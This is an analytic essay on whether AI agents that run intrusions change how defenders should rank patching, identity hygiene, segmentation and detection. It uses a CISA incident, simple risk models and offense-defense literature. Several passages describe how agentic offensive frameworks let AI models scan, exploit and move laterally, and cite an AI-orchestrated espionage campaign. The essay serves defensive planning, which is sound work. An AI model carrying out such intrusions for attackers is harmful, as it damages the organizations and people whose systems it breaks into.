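# Do Autonomous Attackers Change Which Defensive Controls Matter Most?

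## The four controls and what it means for one to matter most

Network defenders put much of their effort into four kinds of control. They install software fixes (patching), keep accounts and permissions in order (identity hygiene), divide the network into parts (segmentation), and detect and stop intruders (detection and response). No organization has the staff or money to do all four perfectly, so defenders have to decide which matter most. Their priorities took shape when people did the hacking by hand.

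Software agents built on large language models can now do much of that work. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, reports "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports an FBI finding that AI-enabled campaigns have hit organizations around the world since at least October 2026. Whether this changes how the four controls rank depends on what each one does during an intrusion and on what "matters most" means.

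### One intrusion, step by step

In September 2025 CISA published an account of a fairly ordinary break-in at a large US federal agency in July 2024. The agency ran GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, on machines that anyone on the internet could reach. On 30 June a vulnerability in GeoServer became public. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers never intended, and this one let a stranger run commands on the machine without logging in. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a flaw, and a patch is the maker's correction. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before any patch exists. The GeoServer flaw was not a zero-day, since the agency had eleven days' warning before intruders exploited it on 11 July. The flaw gave them initial access, the first entry into the network.

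They then installed tools to keep their foothold and tried to raise their privileges, which determine what an account may do on a machine. To get further they needed credentials, the passwords or keys that identify a user to a system, and they got them mostly by guessing at high volume. By 14 July they were running commands on a separate web server, and from there they reached a database server. Moving between machines in this way is called lateral movement. To steal data, an intruder on a database server needs only to copy the records and send them out over a connection that is already open. On 24 July they entered a second GeoServer through the same flaw. The agency's security team noticed alerts from the database server on 31 July and contained the intrusion on 1 August.

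Patching would have been the first control to take effect. If the agency had installed the fix before 11 July, the intruders could not have used the flaw to enter through either GeoServer. A fix installed between 11 and 24 July would have protected the second GeoServer, but the intruders would already have been inside. The official deadline would not have helped, because CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on 15 July, and on 24 July the agency still had time left under federal rules. The benefit of patching depended on the exposure window, the period in which attackers can exploit a weakness that the defender has not yet patched.

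Identity hygiene means keeping accounts, passwords, keys and permissions few, current, narrow and strongly verified. It could not have prevented the entry itself, because the GeoServer flaw required no login, but it is relevant to the password guessing that followed. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, so a guessed password is not enough. Narrow permissions also matter because the intruders took over accounts that the web services ran under, and limiting what such accounts can do limits what an intruder can do with them.

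Segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The agency restricted traffic inside its network, but the intruders used a tool to get around the restrictions by relaying their traffic through the captured web server. Attackers can get past a boundary if they control a machine that is allowed to cross it. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends finer divisions, in which each layer of an application can communicate only with the layers directly above and below it, in *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (2026), a paper sponsored by the network equipment maker Cisco.

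Detection and response means noticing an intruder and acting to stop the intrusion. The agency had monitoring software on many of its machines, and on 15 July that software flagged one of the intruders' tools on the first GeoServer, but nobody saw the alert. The web server had no such software. The dwell time, the period an intruder is present before anyone notices, was about three weeks. Had someone seen the alert, it could have been four days, though that would still have been too late to keep the intruders off the web server. Once the team responded, it contained the intrusion within a day. The investigation was slow because the agency's response plan had no procedure for outside help and CISA had to wait for a change-control board before it could install its own tools.

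Reducing what the internet can reach makes all four controls easier. With fewer exposed machines, there are fewer urgent patches, fewer login pages where attackers can guess passwords, fewer starting points for an intruder to move from, and fewer places to watch. If the GeoServers had been reachable only from inside the agency, the flaw would still have existed, but an outsider would have needed some other way in first.

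### Degrees of autonomy

Vendors use "autonomous" loosely. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrowed a scale from self-driving cars to sort out their claims. At level 1, a person uses hacking tools and makes every decision. At level 2, a language model suggests a plan and the person carries it out. At level 3, the system scans and exploits on its own in well-defined situations, and a person handles the unusual cases. At level 4, the system does the whole job under human supervision. Level 5 requires no human under any conditions, and he considered it an aspiration. He counted any point at which a person can veto the system as human involvement. XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, therefore fell short of level 5, because its makers' security team reviewed its reports before submitting them.

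That test suits a product that customers must trust better than it suits attackers. A security firm that files hundreds of false reports loses its reputation, but an intruder whose agent fails at hundreds of targets loses very little, and so has less reason to keep a person in the loop. Some of Mayoral-Vilches's doubts about capability are also out of date. He thought that complex multi-step exploits often needed an intuition that AI lacked, but by December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

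*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) more usefully defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, so one attacker can use a model as an assistant while another uses the same model to do the work of a whole team.

Defenders need to distinguish only three degrees of autonomy. In the first, a person asks an assistant for a script or a convincing email and does the rest by hand, so the intrusion still moves at a human pace. In the second, a person picks the targets and an agent does the scanning, entry and lateral movement, perhaps stopping for a few approvals. In the third, the agent picks the targets too. An autonomous attacker is an AI agent that carries out most steps of an intrusion itself, even if a person chooses the target, so the term covers only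 the second and third degrees. The espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was of the second degree. Anthropic estimated that AI did as much as 90 percent of the work, and CRN's *How Autonomous AI Cyberattacks Will Transform Security* repeats that estimate. Agentic offensive frameworks (ARTEX is the one most in the news) connect a language model to hacking tools so that it can run an intrusion in many steps, and they have since made the same arrangement available to ordinary criminals.

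Three properties of such an attacker could affect the controls: speed, scale and low cost. Speed is the time between one step and the next. In the federal break-in, the intruders took eleven days to get in and up to three more to reach a second machine, and an agent could shorten both gaps. Scale is the number of targets and routes an attacker can try at once, so an agent might try every exposed GeoServer in the same week. Low cost affects which targets are worth attacking and how long it pays to keep trying. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the fall in cost to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

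An attacker's speed and low cost don't always go together. A fast attacker that is expensive to run will still choose a few rich victims, while a slow one that costs almost nothing can try everybody, including small firms. Only 27 percent of small firms use MFA, according to the survey that CRN cites.

### Three meanings of "matters most"

Diana Kelley, the security chief of an AI security startup, told CRN that "foundational controls matter more than ever." She could have meant any of three things. A control may matter most because it prevents the most breaches today. It may matter most because it has the largest marginal value, meaning one more unit of effort on it lowers expected harm more than the same effort elsewhere, with the other controls held fixed. Or it may be indispensable, meaning no amount of effort on the others can make up for its absence.

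A hypothetical firm shows how these can differ. Its network has no internal divisions, so segmentation plays no part. The firm faces 100 serious attempts a year: 70 use known flaws, 24 use guessed or stolen passwords, and six use zero-days. Patching blocks 66 of the 70. MFA, which covers only some accounts, blocks 14 of the 24. Nothing blocks the zero-days. Twenty intruders get in, the monitoring team stops half of them before they reach any data, and the firm suffers ten breaches. A fixed amount of money would buy the firm any one of three improvements: patches for two of the four known flaws that still let intruders in, MFA that blocks eight of the ten remaining password entries, or a monitoring team that stops 60 percent of intruders instead of 50.

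| Control | Breaches it prevents now | Further breaches the same money would prevent | Attempts that only this control can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| MFA | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 10 | 2 | 6 |

Patching prevents the most breaches, because without it 66 more intruders would get in and half of them would succeed. The firm should still spend its next money on MFA, since it already patches well and many of its accounts lack a second check. Monitoring is the one control the firm cannot do without, because the six zero-day attempts get through however much it spends on patching and MFA.

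If attackers move fast enough that 30 of the 66 attempts patching used to block arrive before the patch does, 50 intruders get in. The same money spent on monitoring now prevents five breaches, one more than MFA, and monitoring comes first in every column. All of this assumes that the team still stops half of the intruders, which is less certain when attackers are faster.

### The rival answers

Officials in both Britain and the United States hold that the ranking of controls stays the same and only the pace of attacks changes. CISA's 2026 alert states that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed vulnerabilities that organizations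 have "tolerated for far too long." According to the summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to leave the goals of hostile actors much as they are and to make their attacks faster, larger in scale and more efficient. The factual claim is probably right, but it does not settle the ranking, because in the invented firm the attackers used the same techniques before and after, and the order still changed.

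Others argue that patching becomes more important. AI tools are finding old flaws in large numbers, and once a flaw is published, attackers try to exploit it before defenders install the fix. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave," The Record reported, and the Cloud Security Alliance wants networks that can take updates within hours. When Horne spoke in early November, vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses those attackers used were new. The case for patching also depends on defenders being able to patch in time when they try.

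If they cannot, patching becomes less important relative to the controls that limit damage after entry. In the same paper, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that an attacker needs one working exploit for one flaw, while the defender, even with a patch available, must find every affected machine, test the fix and install it without breaking anything. Internal boundaries give the defender time to do this. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike reached a similar conclusion about zero-days, telling CRN that organizations should expect some that they cannot get ahead of and should concentrate on catching the intruder quickly. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Cisco makes the equipment that divides networks and CrowdStrike sells monitoring, so the argument needs measurements to support it but should not be dismissed.

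A last group thinks detection loses its value unless defenders automate it. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told CRN that "you can't defend against machine-speed attackers with human-speed operators." Paul Nguyen, who co-founded an identity security startup, made the same complaint about companies that fix access problems through a queue of IT tickets. The federal agency's case partly supports them, since its staff missed the alert that mattered and took a day to act on the later ones. But an agent that works fast may also be easier to notice. CISA advises defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity as a sign of these frameworks, and to name in advance the people authorized to carry out containment steps that the organization has already approved and tested. A human team's effectiveness would then depend on whether it can cut the intruder off before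 the intruder reaches the data, and each of these takes hours or minutes.

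## How speed, scale and cost change the value of each control

A small model can show how the value of each control changes as attackers become faster, more numerous and cheaper to run. Its inputs are illustrative, so its results indicate the direction and rough size of each change but do not estimate any real organization's risk.

### Patching against a faster attacker

Let P be patch latency, the number of days between the release of a fix and its installation on every affected machine. Let E be the time to exploit, the number of days between the release of the fix and the first attack, with a negative value if the attack came first. The exposure window is

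W = max(0, P − E)

A firm that patches in 43 days against attackers who need 30 is exposed for 13 days, but if it patches in 20 days, it is never exposed. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses almost the same formula but divides the attackers' time by a factor that represents help from AI. Dividing can shorten that time but can't make it negative, so this version leaves out attacks that start before a fix exists.

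Suppose that L relevant flaws come to light each year, meaning flaws that outsiders can reach and that attackers do use. Each is open for W days, so on an average day L × W / 365 of them are open. If they turn up at random moments, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is

1 − exp(−L·W/365)

With six relevant flaws a year and a 42-day window, 0.69 flaws are open on average, and the chance that at least one is open is 0.50. The table gives this chance for three attacker speeds and three patching speeds. The 43 days and the minus seven days are averages from 2026 industry reports cited in Atkinson's *Security Stagflation*.

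| Time to exploit | Patching takes 43 days | Patching takes 3 days | Patching is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the fix | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day after the fix | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 7 days before the fix | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Cutting patch latency from 43 days to three lowers the chance that a firm has an open flaw on a given day by 19 percentage points against the slow attacker and by 47 points against the attacker who needs a day. Faster attackers therefore make fast patching more valuable, but only up to a point. When the attack comes a week before the fix, the same cut lowers the chance by 41 points and leaves it at 15%. Against that attacker, even a firm that installed every fix as soon as it appeared would have an open flaw on about one day in nine.

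A firm that patches slowly gains little from patching modestly faster. Against the one-day attacker, going from 43 days to 33 lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.41, while going from 13 to 3 lowers it from 0.18 to 0.03. The last ten days saved lower the chance more than the first ten because, when windows are long, some flaw is usually open anyway. A firm that cannot realistically get below a few weeks may do better to spend its money on another control.

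Attackers now need much less time to develop an exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had turned a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in half a day, for under $1,000. A harder exploit, which chained two flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks for each flaw.

Atkinson, the chief information security officer of the Center for Internet Security, argues that "patch faster" is not a strategy against a negative time to exploit, and that defenders can neutralize much of the window by isolating the exposed path. In the model, isolating half of the firm's exposed software by taking it off the internet lowers L from six to three, and the chance that remains even with instant patching falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

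P also depends on how many flaws arrive. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat patching as a queue, and delays in a queue rise sharply as it nears capacity. If a team can fix one flaw a day and 0.8 arrive, the average flaw is fixed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 days after it joins the queue. If arrivals rise ten percent, to 0.88 a day, the average is 8.3 days, and at 0.95 it is 20. The defender has to find a flaw before it can join the queue, and Cosandal and colleagues prove that a fixed total of effort prevents the most exploitation when finding and fixing keep equal pace. A firm that takes 14 days to work out which machines have a flaw and one day to patch them would save seven days by doubling the speed of its search, but half a day by doubling the speed of its patching.

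The flood of new flaws may not increase the amount of urgent patching, however. Atkinson quotes an estimate by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, that attackers are likely to target only about 7 percent of the flaws published in 2026, and that the work of patching those has stayed nearly flat. This helps teams that can quickly identify the 7 percent, but a team that treats every critical rating as urgent will still have more to patch.

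### Detection as a race

Once an intruder is inside, the defender has to contain the intrusion before the attacker reaches the goal. The attacker's mean time from entry to the goal is A, and the defender's mean containment time is D. If both times are exponentially distributed, meaning that the chance of finishing in the next hour does not depend on how much time has already passed, the defender contains the intrusion in time with probability A/(A + D).

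A team that needs 24 hours on average to contain an intrusion beats an intruder who needs 120 hours with probability 120/144, or 0.83. If an agent does the intruder's work in five hours and the team gets no faster, the probability falls to 5/29, or 0.17. Automated containment within an hour brings it back to 0.83, because the outcome depends only on the ratio of the two times and each side is now 24 times faster. The formula ignores the harm when an automatic system cuts off a legitimate machine by mistake, which is the main reason firms hesitate to automate.

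Segmentation increases A, the time the attacker needs. If internal boundaries stretch the agent's five hours to 50, the 24-hour team wins with probability 0.68 and a one-hour team with 0.98. Segmentation and detection support each other, because with nobody watching, D has no limit and the defender's chance is close to zero whatever A is. Once the defender is ahead, they also begin to replace each other, so the same boundaries add 0.50 to the 24-hour team's chance but only 0.15 to the one-hour team's. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI defender slowed an AI attacker about threefold on one simulated enterprise network. In this model, that would lengthen the five hours to 15 and raise the 24-hour team's chance from 0.17 to 0.38.

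*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) models an intruder who must pass n barriers, each taking time τ, while the defender detects intruders at rate λ. The chance that the intruder gets through undetected is exp(−λτn). Lohn concluded that defenders need not be as fast as attackers if they put up enough barriers. The conclusion holds, but defenders need more barriers against an autonomous attacker that passes each one faster. If a team takes 24 hours on average to detect an intruder, five barriers of ten hours each let the intruder through undetected with probability 0.12. If an agent passes each barrier in an hour, the probability rises to 0.81, and doubling the number of barriers only lowers it to 0.66.

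Containment time includes both the time to detect the intruder and the time to act. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, models the two separately. In its worked example, harm comes after 50 seconds on average and detection after ten, so a defender who could act instantly would contain the intruder before harm with probability 0.83. A fixed delay of 30 seconds between detection and containment lowers this to 0.46, and instant detection would raise it only to 0.55. In the federal break-in, better alarms would not have shortened CISA's wait for the change-control board.

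Scale also makes D worse. If five intrusions start together and one team handles them in turn at 24 hours each, the average containment time is 72 hours, and the chance of containing a five-hour agent in time falls to 0.06. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises companies to rehearse five incidents in one week rather than the usual one.

### Many attempts, and paths that do not exist

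If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, an attacker who makes 500 tries has a 0.99 chance of succeeding at least once. A control that halves p lowers that chance only to 0.92. The control would have to cut p about sevenfold to lower it to 0.5.

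How bad this is depends on how the tries are spread across firms. If they are spread over 500 firms, they produce five victims on average, and halving p prevents two or three of those. If a single firm faces all 500, one success is enough to harm it, and the formula is often wrong for that firm. Suppose that one firm in a hundred has left a working key to its cloud account in public code. An attacker who checks a randomly chosen firm finds a key with probability 0.01. Checking the same firm 500 times leaves the probability at 0.01, because the key is either there or not. The probability of finding at least one key rises to 0.99 only if the attacker checks 500 different firms.

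*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the general rule that repeated tries eventually succeed on every target where a single try has any chance of success. The paper compares two populations in which the average try succeeds one time in ten and the results of repeated tries are equally correlated. In the first, every target has some chance of falling, so with enough tries they all fall. In the second, 47 percent of targets have no chance of falling, so at most 53 percent ever fall. A finite test cannot reliably tell a tiny chance from none. If a weakness works once in a thousand tries, a test of a hundred tries will miss it about nine times in ten, so a clean penetration test is weak evidence that a path is closed. The system's design can provide better evidence, for example if a key no longer exists or no rule permits a connection.

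A control that only slows an attacker loses much of its value when the attacker is persistent, while one that removes a way in does not. Suppose a login page permits ten guesses an hour, each with a 1% chance of success. A person who gives up after two hours has an 18% chance of getting in, but an agent that keeps going for 50 hours has a 99% chance. The rate limit protected the account mainly because people get bored. Deleting the account, or requiring a hardware key that the attacker doesn't have, works equally well against 20 guesses and 500.

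Lohn came close to this distinction in 2019 when he separated a "blockade" strategy, in which barriers should stop the attacker, from a "delay" strategy, in which they only need to hold the attacker up until somebody notices. But his blockade barriers can still fail on any try. Anthropic drew the distinction in its April 2026 advice. It says controls that work by friction, such as extra hops between machines, rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message, lose much of their value against an attacker that can grind through tedious steps. The company prefers credentials tied to a physical device, short-lived tokens, and networks where the unwanted route does not exist, instead of merely being awkward to use. It bases the advice on what its own security teams have seen work and fail, and does not quantify the difference.

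Friction still helps if someone is monitoring for attacks. Fifty hours of password guessing is long and noisy, and a team with a 24-hour containment time would stop it with probability 0.68. A defender who responds can also make later tries less likely to work. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) models a defender who learns from each attempt and shows that, if the defender learns well enough, the number of machines an attacker can take grows only with the logarithm of the time spent. As an illustration, if the 0.01 chance of success per try halved after every 50 tries, the chance of ever getting in would level off at 0.63.

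Segmentation can be either kind of control. Anthropic calls it a "backstop" and prefers that each service check every caller's identity. A rule that blocks all traffic between two parts of a network removes a path only if no machine is exempt, and in the federal break-in the web server was exempt.

Faghani's simulation shows how little segmentation can achieve when it only weakens connections. It has 260 systems, a few of them highly connected, and AI tools that find flaws eight times faster than before. Segmentation weakened every connection by 60 percent and removed none. The compromised share of the network, weighted by importance, was 0.83 with segmentation, 0.66 with doubled patching capacity and 0.62 with both. Faster patching therefore did more than segmentation, although the paper's abstract claims that segmentation can do more in such networks. One reason is that unpatched systems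 are also easier to spread to, so patching slows lateral movement as well.

Some of the clearest cases of removal are in identity hygiene, and the exposure-window formula applies to them too. If a firm leaks one key a year on average and each leaked key works for another 365 days, the chance that at least one works on a given day is 0.63. If keys expire after a day, the chance is 0.003. Expiry doesn't depend on a vendor acting first, so the minus seven days that limit patching don't apply. Expiry helps less against an agent that is already inside, because the agent can use a one-hour token before it expires.

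### Cheap attempts and small targets

Many people and firms with poor security have never suffered an attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a Microsoft paper from before language models, attributes this to the cost of attacks. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, but a targeted attack takes effort for each victim. Targeted attackers therefore have to pick victims whose value is unusually high and easy to see.

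If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, it is profitable on average when the victim is worth more than c/p to the attacker. With p = 0.01 and $500 of skilled labor per attempt, that threshold is $50,000. If an agent makes the attempt for $5, the threshold falls to $500. Somebody still has to collect the money, but the attacker pays for that only after a success. A firm worth $20,000 to an attacker therefore becomes worth attacking. Halving p would not protect it, because the threshold would rise only to $1,000. The firm would have to cut p more than fortyfold to make the attack unprofitable again.

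Software follows the same rule. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users. As exploits get cheaper, flaws in those programs become worth using, and L rises for every firm that relies on niche software. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) also concludes that if AI gives attackers more success per dollar, systems that were once too expensive to break into become targets.

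Low cost also brings in more attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates the volume of attacks as attempts per attacker times the number of attackers. If AI doubled the attempts per attacker and tripled the number of attackers, firms would face six times as many attempts. The paper's modeled estimates, which cover both small and large targets, generally show more attacks in total.

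A small firm without a monitoring team might take ten days to contain an intrusion, which gives it a 0.02 chance of containing a five-hour agent before it finishes. That leaves the firm with controls that work without anyone watching. Anthropic's advice to organizations without security staff consists largely of such controls: automatic updates, hosted services that somebody else patches, and passkeys or hardware keys on every account that accepts them.

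### How far the assumptions matter

The average time to exploit usually makes the defender's position look better than it is. Suppose that attackers exploit half of all flaws 44 days before the fix and the other half 30 days after it. The average is still seven days before the fix. A firm that patches in 43 days still has a 0.56 chance of an open flaw, but one that patches in three days has a 0.32 chance, about double the 0.15 in the table. Fast patching therefore helps less than the average implies, and the risk that no patching can remove is larger.

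Patch times also vary between machines. If a firm updates 99 machines in a day and the hundredth after 60 days, the average wait is 1.6 days, but an attacker needs only the one still unpatched. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) therefore recommends setting a target for the time taken to patch all affected machines. Random variation matters most against slow attackers. If P and E are both exponentially distributed, the average window is P²/(P + E). Against the 30-day attacker, a 43-day patcher's chance of an open flaw then rises from 0.19 to 0.34, while a three-day patcher's stays close to zero. The figures barely change against the one-day attacker. Faster attackers still raise the value of fast patching, though by less than the table implies.

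The few flaws that defenders are slow to find can even account for most exploits. In a numerical example from Cosandal and colleagues, attackers attract other attackers to an open flaw, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times before it is patched. Doubling the capabilities of both attackers and defenders makes the expected number infinite, because the slow-to-find flaws gather attackers faster than defenders find them. This result depends on leaving two rates unchanged, the arrival of new flaws and the pace at which each attacker finishes and leaves. If those doubled too, the whole process would run twice as fast and the average would stay at 34.

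Independence between barriers matters as much as independence between tries. Adding an independent barrier that lets through one try in ten would lower the chance of at least one success in 500 tries from 0.99 to 0.39, which is far better than halving p. The new barrier adds almost nothing if the same administrator password opens it and the old ones. Lohn showed that similarity among attackers helps the defender, because whatever stops one tends to stop the rest. Agents built on the same few models are probably alike in this way. But a method that works on one firm will also work on every firm with the same setup, so victims are likely to come in clusters.

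The least realistic assumption is that times are exponentially distributed, since real containment and real intrusions both include steps that take a minimum time. The table shows the race under two alternatives. In the first, containment always takes exactly its average time. In the second, the intruder has to complete five steps in a row, each with an exponentially distributed time. This second version follows from the step-counting result in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026).

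| Attacker's mean time | Mean containment time | Both exponential | Containment time fixed | Five-step intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 24 hours | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 5 hours | 24 hours | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 5 hours | 1 hour | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 50 hours | 24 hours | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The order of the rows never changes, and the collapse always occurs when only the attacker speeds up. The 0.17 is fragile because it depends on the occasional day when the team is quick. A team that always needs a full day beats a five-hour agent in about one in a hundred intrusions, so hiring a few more analysts to cut its time from 24 hours to 20 would gain it almost nothing.

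## Arguments over whether AI favors attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Many officials believe that attackers have the easier job in computing, and AI has renewed the argument because it can do skilled work for either side. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that AI had historically helped defenders, who used it to distribute defenses against new threats quickly, but that future models could favor attackers by removing the human delays that slow their operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open, partly because tools that find software flaws help both sides.

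### What a balance would measure

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and conflict at Cornell University, defined the offense-defense balance in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) as the benefit of an attack minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost. She applied this to Stuxnet, the US-Israeli worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. She estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, so the defense had the advantage on cost alone. But both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to base its decisions on cost. She concluded that a balance exists only for a particular operation between particular adversaries.

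Slayton (2017) pointed out in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that people also mean different things when they say attackers or defenders are favored. Some mean the relative cost of attack and defense, some mean the payoff per unit of effort, and others mean the advantage of moving first. The four controls affect these differently. Identity hygiene mostly raises the cost of getting in. Segmentation and detection lower the payoff, because an intruder reaches less or has less time. Patching is largely a contest over who moves first. Cheaper attacks and less time to patch are therefore separate problems, even if both count as a shift toward offense.

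Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. He also thought that wargames and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks, could supply the success probabilities that Slayton doubted anyone would get. Slayton replied that an organizer of the National Security Agency's annual defense exercise had told her that his team did not count attempts because counting would distract the people making them, and that the exercise was too artificial to produce good data anyway. AI agents make attempts easy to count, because software can log every command and its price, but they don't make the setting less artificial.

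AI has also weakened one of Slayton's premises. She found that skilled labor dominated the costs of Stuxnet for both sides, and AI now supplies much of that labor cheaply. Her argument that poor management causes most defensive failures holds up better, because cheaper engineers do little for a firm that cannot decide who may restart a server.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. They compared defense to building a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length can far more than double its value.

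In their model of software, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so on average the attacker holds

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds two, the attacker holds 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker holds 2.5, but if each finds eight the number drops back to 1.6, and when each has found all ten it is zero. Extra effort helps the attacker until each side has found half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Since AI makes searching cheaper, its effect in the model is the same as more effort by both sides.

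The later stage arrives only if defenders find flaws faster than developers create new ones, as Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves say. AI now writes a great deal of code, so this is far from assured. How much the two sides' discoveries overlap also matters. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagined a strong defensive agent that anticipates a million methods of attack and a weak offensive agent that thinks of a thousand. The attacker needs only one method outside the million. If the million covered 99.9 percent of all methods and the attacker's thousand were a random draw, the attacker would still have a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. If the defender anticipates everything the attacker finds, the chance is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise concluded that overlap favors the defender, and they thought automated tools might overlap more than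 human searchers do.

A more serious problem for defenders is that the model assumes they close a flaw as soon as they find it. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender, but in practice a software company finds the flaw and writes the fix, and thousands of customers then have to install it. If one customer has installed a share q of the available fixes, the number of flaws the attacker can use against that customer becomes A × (1 − qD/N). Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an attacker may be able to use every flaw whose fix the customer hasn't installed, including flaws the attacker never found itself. The table applies both changes to the ten-flaw system.

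| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the customer installs every fix | Usable flaws if it installs half | Usable flaws if it installs half and attackers learn from published fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If attackers rely on their own discoveries, the advantage eventually turns toward the defender only for customers who install more than half of their fixes. If attackers also learn from published fixes, the number of usable flaws does fall at the end for a customer who installs half, but five out of ten remain. This resembles missile defense, which Garfinkel and Dafoe also studied. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, so when both sides fire more missiles, more get through, and the defense never catches up.

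By this argument, patching becomes more valuable for organizations that install nearly every fix. Many do not. According to *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, defenders fully fixed about 26 percent of known exploited flaws last year. For organizations that leave many fixes uninstalled, the growing number of discoveries strengthens the case for controls that work even when nobody knows about the flaw, such as segmentation, detection, or taking the software off the internet. The software company's effort can even hurt these organizations, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and exploit it wherever the fix hasn't been installed.

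### Success signals and live systems

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that AI favors attackers. He began with a maxim, which he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. Martin (2026) set out the reasoning that follows from the maxim in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

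An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator, so it can try something, check the result and try again without asking anyone. Defensive work often has no such signal. If a defender changes a firewall rule and nothing bad happens for a month, the rule may have stopped an attack or there may have been no attack to stop.

An attacker also loses little when an attack fails, while a defensive action can disrupt the systems the defender is trying to keep running. A patch can take down the remote-access service, and a new firewall rule can cut off part of the business. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded airlines. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, so defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do.

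His premise about signals is too broad, however. Many defensive tasks have a clear result. A test can show whether the old exploit still works after a patch, whether a revoked key still opens the account, or whether one server can still reach another, but it can't easily show whether somebody needed the key. Attackers also act on signals that can mislead them. An intruder whose malware makes contact doesn't know whether a security team is watching, and Lohn points out that attackers often work slowly for fear of setting off an alert.

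The premise about live systems is stronger. Mayoral-Vilches and others pitted AI attackers against AI defenders in an experiment. The defenders patched a flaw in 54 percent of runs, but they did so while keeping the service fully available throughout in only 24 percent of all runs.

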